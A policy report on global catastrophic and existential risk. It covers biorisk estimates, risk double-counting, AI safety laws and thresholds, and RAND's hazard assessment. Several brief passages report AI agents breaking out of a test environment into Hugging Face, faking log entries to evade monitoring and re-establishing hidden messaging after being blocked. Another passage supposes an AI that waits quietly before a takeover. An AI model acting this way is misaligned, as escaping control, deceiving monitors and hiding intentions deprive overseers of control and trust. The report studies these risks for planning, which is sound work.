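Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills at least x people is x^(−a). For chemical and biological terrorism, a is about 0.5, so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about a third as likely. The chance that an attack kills at least 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.000014. Assuming one attack a year and a one in ten chance that humanity never recovers from such a loss, the risk is 1.4 in a million a year. For wars, a is 0.41, which raises the chance of at least 5 billion deaths to about 0.0001. Assuming that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons cause the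 deaths in a tenth of wars that deadly, and that a tenth of those end in extinction, the risk is 0.5 in a million a year.

The terrorism calculation extrapolates from attacks with at most thousands of casualties to ones with billions. It also assumes that every attack kills at least one person. Of the 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents that the paper counts, apparently only two killed anybody, so the same method should give an estimate some thirty times lower. The estimates may also be too low, because the power law and the laboratory model are both based on the past, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the main danger is future technology that lets far more people make biological weapons.

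They then asked what it would cost to reduce the risk, using the formula

cost per life-year saved = C / (N × L × R)

C is the money spent, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each and R the share of the risk that the money removes. They set C at 250 billion dollars, their estimate of the cost of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and keeping them there for a century. They assumed that this would remove 20 per cent of ordinary biological risks but only 1 per cent of the risk of extinction, because someone designing a pathogen to kill everyone would try to defeat medical defences. For L, they assumed that without extinction 10 billion people would live on Earth for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and used the round figure of 10^16 life-years.

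| Model | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, future generations counted in full | The same, with a 5% yearly discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05 to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016 to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.005 to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Preventing ordinary biological disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year saved. If future generations are counted in full, preventing extinction is at least 100 times better value, even on the lowest estimate of the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that governments should spend more on the worst cases, without abandoning other health spending, and should fund better research before committing large sums.

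The conclusion depends heavily on the number of life-years lost to extinction. The calculation puts this at about two billion times the loss from a disaster that kills 100,000 people, so even a tiny probability of extinction dominates the result. Discounting the future raises the cost per life-year saved about 10,000 times, nearly as much as moving from the highest estimate of the risk to the lowest. With discounting, only the survey model puts the cost below the $100,000 per year of healthy life that rich countries typically consider reasonable, and that model has the weakest evidence. A government that mainly cares about people now alive would need to believe the yearly risk was about 1 in 10,000 for the spending to be worthwhile.

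They also argue that uncertainty about a very low estimate should make people more worried, an argument from a 2010 paper that Ord co-wrote. The overall risk is the model's estimate multiplied by the chance that the model is right, plus the risk if the model is wrong multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is badly mistaken and the risk is really 1 in 10,000. The overall risk is then about 1.1 in a million, eleven times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The argument is sound, but somebody still has to guess the risk if the model is wrong, and the result depends mostly on that guess.

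### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Listing risks by technology can count the same risk twice. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of happening this century, and would have had a 1 per cent chance if AI didn't exist. A list might show 2 per cent under biology and another 1 per cent under AI, for the risk that AI adds. These entries add up to 3 per cent, but the risk is only 2 per cent. Either the biology entry should be 1 per cent, or the AI entry should come with a note that the biology entry already includes it.

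Published risk figures can easily be double-counted. The biosecurity experts surveyed for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* thought that stronger AI could raise the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. If a biosecurity agency reported the 1.5 per cent and an AI agency reported the increase of 1.2 percentage points, adding the two would give 2.7 per cent and count the increase twice. A nuclear war that an AI system's false alarm helped to start could likewise be counted as both a nuclear risk and an AI risk.

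The survey's estimates should not be combined as if they were independent, because MIT's 24 categories overlap heavily. For example, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" are separate entries. If 18 of the categories were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent.

The institute's 2026 panel avoided the problem by directly estimating the risk of catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 were 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. But some panellists argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as largely separate dangers. If every catastrophe in which AI plays some part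 is attributed to AI, its share of the risk will grow as people use it more, even if the total risk does not.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

Karger argues for stating numerical estimates because people already rely on them implicitly. When a legislature holds hearings on AI and extinction, its members are assuming that the risk is large enough to matter. Stating a figure lets others argue that it is too high and explain why. He compares this with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Forecasts have already been of some use in showing where people disagree. Two groups' nuclear forecasts differed by a factor of two for catastrophe but seven for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute inferred that the groups disagree more about nuclear winter, which scientists can study, than about the chance of war.

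The opposite view is that these dangers involve deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes, and that a numerical estimate hides that uncertainty. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the institute's own survey of the public, in which people gave extinction a probability about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. The two versions also gave different examples of unlikely events, so either the format or the examples could have caused the difference. Practised forecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much. Karger himself says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

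Estimates are also difficult because the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) tried to catalogue everything that could plausibly go wrong, and found that causes it hadn't thought of were still among the most likely sources of catastrophe. One member worried that the usual rules for updating probabilities break down when the right category isn't on the list. Ord dealt with this by giving unforeseen human-made risks a separate 1 in 30 chance, the same as engineered pandemics. It is hard to say what evidence could lower that estimate to 1 in 300.

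Doubts of this kind led the RAND team that studied extinction from AI to work without probabilities. That is reasonable for judging whether something is possible, but it doesn't help a government choose between a vaccine factory and a missile-warning upgrade. Probability estimates are good enough to separate the risk of asteroids from that of nuclear war, since every group in the tournament that answered put the two far apart. They also help compare one person's forecasts for the same danger under different conditions, because a habit of guessing too high affects all of them. They aren't good enough to show whether engineered pathogens or nuclear war is more likely to end humanity, and a budget based on the ratio between those two risks would depend on whom the government asked.

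Some decisions do not need precise estimates. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra 10,000 dollars, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different dangers. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed eightfold. When asked how to spend 50 billion dollars in a world that had so far spent nothing on these dangers, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear weapons first.

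## Where do laws and company rules draw the line for a catastrophe?

Lawmakers and AI companies specify how bad an outcome would have to be, or what a technology would have to be able to do, before somebody has to act. They have mostly avoided putting a probability on these catastrophes. Their thresholds are very far apart. California's AI law can treat an incident that seriously injures 51 people as a catastrophe, while the lowest common threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths.

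### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Act in December 2022 as Subtitle A of Title LXXIII in Public Law 117-263, the annual defence authorisation law. An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have set up an interagency committee and defined some terms differently, so it is a poor guide to the law now in force. The enacted text, in the U.S. Code, gives the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must:

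1. Assess the risk together with more than a dozen other parts of government, from the Department of Defense to NASA.
2. Report to four congressional committees by 23 December 2023, and every ten years after that. The report must give expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years and forecast whether it will rise or fall in the next ten.
3. Add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the plans that coordinate federal agencies in an emergency. The annex must contain a strategy for keeping civilians safe and supplied after a catastrophic incident.
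4. Lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of adding the annex.
5. Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise within a year of holding it.

The annex would change emergency planning the most. Under the U.S. Code, its writers must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed at once, that state and local governments are just as badly affected or barely working, and that the armed forces can give little help because of "armed or cyber conflict" or for some other reason.

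These assumptions are suitably severe, but the strategy is for a "catastrophic incident", which the Act defines by extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area. A very severe earthquake in one region would qualify. The strategy must also include agreements with allies to provide relief, which makes sense if only the United States is affected. After a large nuclear war or a severe pandemic, the allies would probably need relief themselves. The agencies could therefore meet the Act's requirements for the annex without planning for a global catastrophe.

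### What the government has done so far

At least part of the assessment exists. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) commissioned it from RAND, which announced it in its newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) treated it as the department's own, but the study carries a notice that its results do not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy.

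Willis and colleagues say their work meets the Act's "initial requirements" and lays a foundation for the rest. Their list of completed tasks omits the first item Congress asked for, an estimate of the combined risk over 30 years. The omission is defensible, given how much such estimates vary, but Congress still doesn't have the estimate. The next assessment isn't due until December 2033, which is a long time to rely on a judgement about AI that predates the Hugging Face break-in by almost two years.

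There is no public sign of the annex, the exercise or the report that should follow them. Part of the reason may be that Congress set no date for the annex. The exercise is due within a year of the annex and the report within a year of the exercise, so neither deadline starts to run until the annex is written. The government sometimes keeps response plans secret, so a draft may exist, though a national exercise would be hard to hide. The requirement hasn't lapsed, since it was still in the edition of the U.S. Code updated in September 2026.

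FEMA has had more immediate problems. According to CBS News's *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026), Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee warned in May that the agency had lost more than 5,000 employees since January 2025 and that nearly half of its 38 top posts were vacant. Fenton, then its acting head, said he was comfortable with the agency's readiness. FEMA's exercise that month rehearsed a Category 2 hurricane in Louisiana. A presidential review council had just proposed large changes to FEMA's work. In September, a new administrator issued a memorandum on the agency's scope that essentially redefined emergency management, according to *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026).

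How disaster law would apply to an AI or cyber catastrophe is also uncertain. FEMA does most of its work under the Stafford Act, which lets the president declare an emergency or a major disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) explains that these declarations cover natural disasters and, whatever the cause, fires, floods and explosions. President Trump used the Act for COVID-19, but an attack that froze the payment system would fit it less easily. The president could still ask FEMA to coordinate the response, as presidents have for other incidents outside the Act, but without the same aid programmes. When President Carter declared emergencies over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in 1978 and the arrival of Cuban refugees in 1980, officials and senators also argued about whether disaster law was meant for such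 events.

### California and New York

California passed the first American law on the safety of the most capable AI models, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as the law is formally called, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than a billion dollars of damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

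- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Summaries often give the casualty threshold as 50 deaths, as the comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) does. The threshold also counts serious injuries, which makes it a good deal lower. During drafting, it fell from 100 people in an early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee to 50 in a later one.

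Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises the duties, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

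The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most serious control failure so far, but it has to be reported as a critical safety incident only on one reading of the law. The category for loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents did fake entries in their records, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But whether a few clumsy fakes show a materially higher risk is a matter of opinion, and the developer makes that judgement first.

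When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or a billion dollars of damage. Hochul had made her signature conditional on changes, and in March 2026 she signed an amended version that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act uses the term "catastrophic risk", with California's threshold of 50 people. It keeps a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and gives rule-making powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

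The thresholds' usefulness depends on how well regulators can check that companies follow the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law holds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because the legislature removed an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits from 2030. Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

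### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. It imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under this definition the risk comes from the model, whereas elsewhere the term usually refers to failures that spread through connected systems.

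The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's cutoff. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. An incident is serious if, among other things, it leads to a single death, so developers must report events far below California's threshold for a catastrophe.

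A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. It lists four systemic risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation of people. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused.

Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a company knows the figure before it releases a model, when nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so models under a fixed threshold gradually become more dangerous.

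### Company safety frameworks

The leading AI companies began writing their own rules before governments required it. Their thresholds for the worst outcomes are well above California's. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, gave nearly the same figures as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to severe harm without giving a number, and Meta's 2025 framework describes large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible outcomes.

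Engineers cannot test a model for thousands of deaths, so the companies translate the harm into capabilities. OpenAI's framework works roughly like this:

1. The company chooses kinds of harm to track. In 2025 these were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.
2. For each one it describes a "High" level of capability. In biology, that means giving real help to novices trying to make a known threat. In cybersecurity, it includes automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
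3. If tests suggest that a model has reached this level, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it.
4. A higher level, "Critical", requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

OpenAI started to treat models as High in biology in July 2025 and in cybersecurity in February 2026 because it could no longer rule out a capability that it considers a necessary step towards thousands of deaths. The decisions don't imply that anyone expects those deaths. Whether the judgement is sound depends on the link between the capability and the harm, which in biology is uncertain. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than those without it.

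The companies can rewrite these documents, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law has also led to some duplication. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California while keeping its voluntary policy, so it now has two documents about catastrophic risk.

### National and international registers

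The British government's National Risk Register scores risks by their likelihood and by the impact of a reasonable worst case, counting only impact within the United Kingdom. Its top level of impact, "catastrophic", begins at just over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. National planners use the word for an event that would overwhelm the country's services. The worst case for a pandemic is up to 840,000 British deaths. The same death rate across the world would kill about 100 million people, so at least one entry in the register also describes a global catastrophe, though the register does not identify it as one.

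United Nations bodies mostly define catastrophes without numerical thresholds. In 2023 the Secretary-General proposed emergency platforms that would bring governments, companies and aid organisations together after a "complex global shock", meaning an event that harms a significant proportion of the world's population and causes further damage in several sectors. His examples included pandemics, a release of biological agents and destructive activity in cyberspace. The UN disaster office's study of technological risk covered AI and biotechnology but not cyber. The office's 2025 review by Sundaram and Mani was meant as a basic introduction for its staff and partners, so it binds no government.

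### Comparing the scales

| Rule or document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | No number |
| FEMA's budget | Catastrophic event | No number | More than $500 million in federal costs |
| California, and New York as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York, as first signed | Critical harm | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
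| UK National Risk Register | Catastrophic impact | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Common threshold for a global catastrophe | Global catastrophic risk | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion |

California's casualty threshold is about 200,000 times lower than the global one, even if all the victims die, and its dollar threshold is 10,000 times lower. FEMA uses a still lower dollar threshold in its budget planning. It calls an event that costs the federal government $500 million "catastrophic" because it expects to need extra money from Congress to pay for it.

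Billion-dollar disasters are common in the United States. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* (2024) counts 28 weather and climate disasters in 2023 that each cost more than a billion dollars, and an average of 21.6 a year between 2020 and 2023. The 28 disasters killed at least 492 people, or about 18 each, so a typical one would cross the line for money but, counting deaths alone, not the line for people. None was a catastrophe in the sense that Bostrom or Ord had in mind.

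A cyberattack could cost more than a billion dollars without crossing California's billion-dollar threshold, because the law counts only damage to or loss of property, and most of the cost of an outage is lost business. The CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost more than a billion dollars by any estimate, but lawyers could dispute how much of that was loss of property.

### Why lawmakers chose a low line

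A low threshold lets regulators learn from smaller incidents, which are more common and so provide evidence sooner. No AI system has killed 10 million people, and a law that covered only such an event would produce no reports until it was too late to use them. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that to track and respond to the risks, governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they handle the dangers.

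How much smaller incidents reveal about larger ones depends on whether both have the same causes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law with an exponent of 0.5 for biological and chemical terrorism. Under that law, multiplying the minimum death toll by 200,000 makes an attack about 450 times less likely (the square root of 200,000). If AI incidents followed the same pattern, regulators could expect hundreds of incidents that reach California's line for every global catastrophe, which would give them plenty of warning. But a sudden takeover by an AI system might have no smaller versions, because a system waiting for its chance would have a reason to cause no trouble beforehand.

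The low threshold is also easier for courts to apply. A judge can establish whether more than 50 people were hurt and whether a model materially contributed. Proving in advance that a product might set back civilisation would be much harder, and courts might not survive the event itself. The law is modest in scale, though, and so are its penalties. California's maximum is a million dollars per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions.

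A low threshold for catastrophe makes it unclear what people have agreed to. When a developer reports that a model poses little catastrophic risk, readers need to know whether it means harm to 50 people or to a large share of humanity. A survey that finds a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophe" is alarming if the word has the second meaning, but almost unremarkable if it has the first. Rules written for the smaller scale can also leave out things that matter only on the larger one. A company could have good procedures for an incident that injures 60 people, such as withdrawing the model and notifying the state, but they would be useless if nobody could withdraw it. Because the harm has to come from a single incident, the gradual erosion of institutions that Kasirzadeh describes would never count, however far it went.

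Different terms would remove much of the confusion. New York's original "critical harm" and OpenAI's "severe harm" were clearer because neither suggests the end of civilisation. New York gave up its clearer term when it adopted California's wording, which made it easier for companies to comply with both laws.

### Where cyber appears and where it doesn't

| Rule or document | AI | Biology | Cyber |
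|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, 2022 | Only as an "emerging technology" | Pandemics, and as an "emerging technology" | Not listed as a threat; cyber conflict is a planning assumption |
| California and New York | The subject of the law | Weapons that a model helps to make | Attacks by a model without human oversight |
| EU code of practice | The subject of the code | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI that improves itself | Yes | Yes |
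| UK National Risk Register | A chronic risk, analysed separately | Pandemics and deliberate attacks | Attacks on named kinds of infrastructure |
| UN study of existential risk and technology | Yes | Yes | No |
| UN list of complex global shocks | No | Yes | Yes |

Each of the AI rules in the table covers cyberattacks, but lists of global risks often leave them out, mostly because the rules and lists use different scales of harm. The US Act does not name cyberattacks, and RAND read its phrase "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology. A billion-dollar cyberattack is quite likely, and NotPetya cost about ten times that, so any rule with a billion-dollar threshold should cover cyberattacks. Hardly any credible cyberattack scenario reaches 10 trillion dollars. Hacking is also one of the easiest dangerous skills to test, because a model either breaks into the practice network or doesn't,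 while testing whether a model could help cause a pandemic requires substitutes for the real thing.

California's definition has a gap for cyberattacks. A model that helps people make a biological weapon can pose a catastrophic risk under the definition even if people make every decision, but in a cyberattack the model has to act without meaningful human oversight or evade someone's control. The definition would therefore seem to exclude an attack in which a criminal gang used AI to find the weak points in a power grid and then directed the attack itself, however much damage it did. OpenAI's framework covers that case because its test is whether a model removes the obstacles that keep attackers from working on a larger scale.

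## What do the two concepts add to security planning?

Defence ministries have traditionally used threat-based planning, in which analysts assess who might attack, what that adversary can do and what it intends, and ministers fund whatever would deter or defeat it. Risk-based planning starts from possible harms, their likelihood and their severity, whatever their cause. Global catastrophic risk and existential risk belong to the risk-based approach, since neither is defined in terms of an enemy. They change planners' assumptions, especially about how long a crisis will last and whether help will arrive, more than they change what is worth buying.

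### Planning against enemies and planning against harms

Rickli and Vllasi argue that security policy must move from the first approach to the second, partly because more people can now do serious harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 needed only rudimentary technology, and biotechnology and AI may give small groups, or even individuals, much more power than that. Some of the worst disruption is also accidental, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update stopped millions of computers in 2024. They borrow the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "manufactured risks" for the dangers that societies create through their own technology. Because such failures cross borders and spread between industries, Rickli and Vllasi want planners to look for weak spots.

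The argument is strongest for accidents. An analyst who defines a threat as capability combined with intention will overlook anyone who could do great damage without intending to. Such an analyst would not have listed CrowdStrike, the laboratory or vaccine trial that probably released the 1977 influenza virus, or OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Small groups are a harder case. Police and intelligence agencies find some of them, so it helps to know who they are. But nobody can list every group that might want to cause a catastrophe, and deterrence has little effect on groups that, like Aum Shinrikyo, want to bring about the end of the world. Measures that make an attack harder for everyone, such as screening DNA orders, work even when the attacker is unknown.

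A ministry that stopped studying hostile states would lose a lot. Unlike an asteroid, a government that finds one kind of attack blocked will look for another. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends partly on the defence, and planners have to consider how the other side will react. Knowing the attacker also helps them anticipate when an attack would come. If Chinese hackers are in American power networks to prepare for a war, as American agencies believe, the blackout would come during that war, when the army is busy and fuel is already short. States also still have the nuclear weapons and the most skilled hackers, and only they have run biological weapons programmes that got very far.

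| Source of harm | What knowing the adversary adds | What planning from the harm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by a state | Deterrence, warning, arms control | Services that keep running if deterrence fails |
| Attack by an unknown small group | Little until somebody finds the group | Fewer people able to attack, earlier detection |
| Accident | Nothing | Safer practice, quicker repair |
| AI systems acting against instructions | Little, since their aims are hard to establish | Containment, and ways to work without them |

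Rickli and Vllasi concede much of this. They write that conventional military threats have returned since the war in Ukraine and include a short section on great-power competition, mostly about China. Their evidence supports adding risk-based planning to the older kind, a weaker conclusion than the "transition" they call for.

The two approaches sometimes judge the same policy differently. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents to find out which countries could best withstand a global catastrophe. It lists membership of a nuclear alliance as a trade-off, because an ally's nuclear weapons deter attack but also make a country a likelier target if deterrence fails. A threat-based planner will tend to focus on the deterrence and a risk-based planner on the danger of being targeted. A government deciding whether to join an alliance needs to weigh both.

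Risk-based planning also depends on figures that may be very unreliable. Rickli and Vllasi quote a projection that cybercrime would cost more than 10 trillion dollars by 2025, while other estimates put the cost at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A ministry that ranked dangers by cost would put cybercrime near the top or in the middle, depending on which estimate it used.

### RAND's assessment of six hazards

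The 2024 assessment by Willis and colleagues is the main American example of planning from harms. It covers six hazards taken from the 2022 Act: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics (natural or engineered) and supervolcanoes. Cyberattacks are therefore missing, although Congress told emergency planners to allow for cyber conflict. The team assessed how each hazard might unfold, its consequences, what people could do and how good the evidence is.

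All the evidence came from unclassified literature, and the main search covered publications up to September 2023. That cutoff hardly matters for asteroids, but for AI, the judgement that there is "little empirical evidence" predates the laboratory trial of novices and nearly all the evidence on control failures. The judgement would still fairly describe the evidence on catastrophe itself.

The team measured four kinds of consequence.

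| Consequence | What it covers | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Deaths within a few years | From millions or fewer to billions |
| Ecosystem instability | Damage to the natural systems that people depend on | Intensity, area and duration, up to permanent change across the world |
| Societal instability | Disruption of economies and governments | Size of economic losses and degree of government failure |
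| Reduced human capability | Loss of health, social ties or control over one's surroundings | From slight to complete |

A long failure of the payment system might kill few people, but it would score badly on societal instability. A permanent loss of control to AI systems that kept everyone alive and fed would not count as existential under US law, but it would show up in the measure of human capability.

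However, the team chose not to define human capability precisely, because that would mean deciding what it means to be human. They also gave no way to weigh one kind of consequence against another, so two officials could read the same scores and disagree about whether a million deaths is worse than ten years without a functioning government.

### Why the team set probabilities aside

Willis and colleagues reported likelihoods where they had good data. They expect a supereruption about once every 15,000 years, and they expect an asteroid about three kilometres across, big enough to cause worldwide devastation, to hit Earth about once every 10 million years. The published estimates they found for the probability of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They did not centre the study on probability.

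The team had two reasons for not ranking the six hazards by a single number. The first was a lack of evidence. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists understand extreme climate change poorly, so the team thought that asking experts for numbers would not help much in these cases. The second was that the hazards come from very different processes, so ranking them by a single number "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

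Instead they described each hazard as a storyline, a chain of causes and effects. They judged how well people understand each link, which shows planners where to intervene and where research is needed. They were highly confident that people would recover from events short of catastrophe, and moderately confident about recovery from a catastrophe, since people have recovered from some. They had low confidence in their understanding of almost every other step, including whether a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation. They point out that low confidence in their understanding of a step doesn't mean the step is improbable, though readers easily confuse the two.

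Storylines are good for finding weak points, but a government that spends ten times as much on pandemics as on asteroids is still acting as if pandemics were more likely, worse or cheaper to prevent.

### A chart that matches hazards to plans

The assessment's last chapter has a chart with the quality of evidence on one axis and the geographic extent of the consequences on the other. Each part of the chart requires a different way of planning.

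| | Regional consequences | Global consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | Smaller asteroids, the local effects of an eruption, storms made worse by climate change: use the disaster plans that exist, and test them | Natural pandemics, large asteroids, the worldwide effects of an eruption: plan and monitor with other countries |
| Poor evidence | Try plans against many scenarios, and do research to narrow the uncertainty | AI beyond human control, deliberate pandemics, extreme climate change: the same, together with new international arrangements |

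For the hazards with poor evidence, Willis and colleagues advise looking for a robust plan, one that works tolerably well across many different futures, rather than the best plan. To find it, officials write a wide range of scenarios, test their plans against each one to see where they fail, and keep revising the plans as evidence arrives.

The chart sensibly separates AI beyond human control from AI's effects on other hazards, since the evidence for the two is so different. Cyberattacks would also need more than one place on it, because a regional blackout is fairly well understood but a worldwide failure of shared software followed by a recession is not. Neither axis measures how bad or how likely a hazard is, so the chart can help an official decide what sort of plan to write but not how much to spend.

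Willis and colleagues recommend developing plans where there is "adequate evidence". This is awkward for new technologies, because the hazards with the least evidence get research, scenarios and exercises before plans. In their table of measures, they mark response to and recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are so uncertain.

This seems wrong even on the team's own account, in which AI's most significant consequences include worsening pandemics and nuclear war and destabilising critical infrastructure. The columns for pandemics and nuclear war already contain recovery measures, such as stockpiling food and medicine and developing treatments faster, which would be just as useful if AI had contributed to the disaster. A water company that can run its pumps by hand can do so whether a criminal, a foreign army or an AI agent has taken over its computers.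 In RAND's own exercise on an AI crisis the following year, the participants asked for a response plan written in advance. It is uncertain how to recover from a takeover by a system that resists, so the blank is understandable for that case.

### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to check a plan for gaps. It divides the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention stops damage from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive if it does.

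The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that each layer fails:

P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if global)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of starting this century, a 20 per cent chance of then becoming a global catastrophe, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of then killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000. Halving any one of the three probabilities reduces it to 1 in 100,000. The first improvements to a neglected layer of defence are often the cheapest, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

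That conclusion applies only to extinction. In the same example, the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, and the last layer does not affect it. A planner who wants to avoid catastrophe will give more to prevention and response, which also reduce the harm from the many outbreaks that never go global. Someone who mainly fears extinction will care much more about isolated refuges and food for survivors. This is one of the few places where choosing between the two concepts would directly change a budget.

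| Danger | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Screening DNA orders, safer laboratories | Early detection, vaccines, limits on travel | Food and power with fewer workers, isolated communities |
| Mirror bacteria | Never making them | Very little once they are in the soil | Very little |
| Loss of control of AI | Testing, secure test environments | Cutting off access and computing power | Services that can run without AI |
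| Cyberattack on power or payments | Prompt updates, separate networks | Disconnecting machines, restoring backups | Manual operation, cash, spare equipment |

Mirror bacteria are the clearest exception to spreading money across the layers, because nearly all the available defence is prevention. OpenAI's prevention failed in July 2026, when its agents resumed using the shared software store for messages within two days of its replacement. Hugging Face's response worked better, because it locked the agents out. A company that had relied entirely on its test environment would have had no other defence.

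One event can also weaken several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such events risk factors, and cyberattacks appeared to be risk factors when judged by their likely death toll. A ransomware attack during a pandemic damages the response layer by blocking access to hospital records, and it damages resilience if it also reaches food distributors. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the wrong answer if the planner estimated each one assuming peace and working computers.

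### What fails, how it spreads and why nobody stopped it

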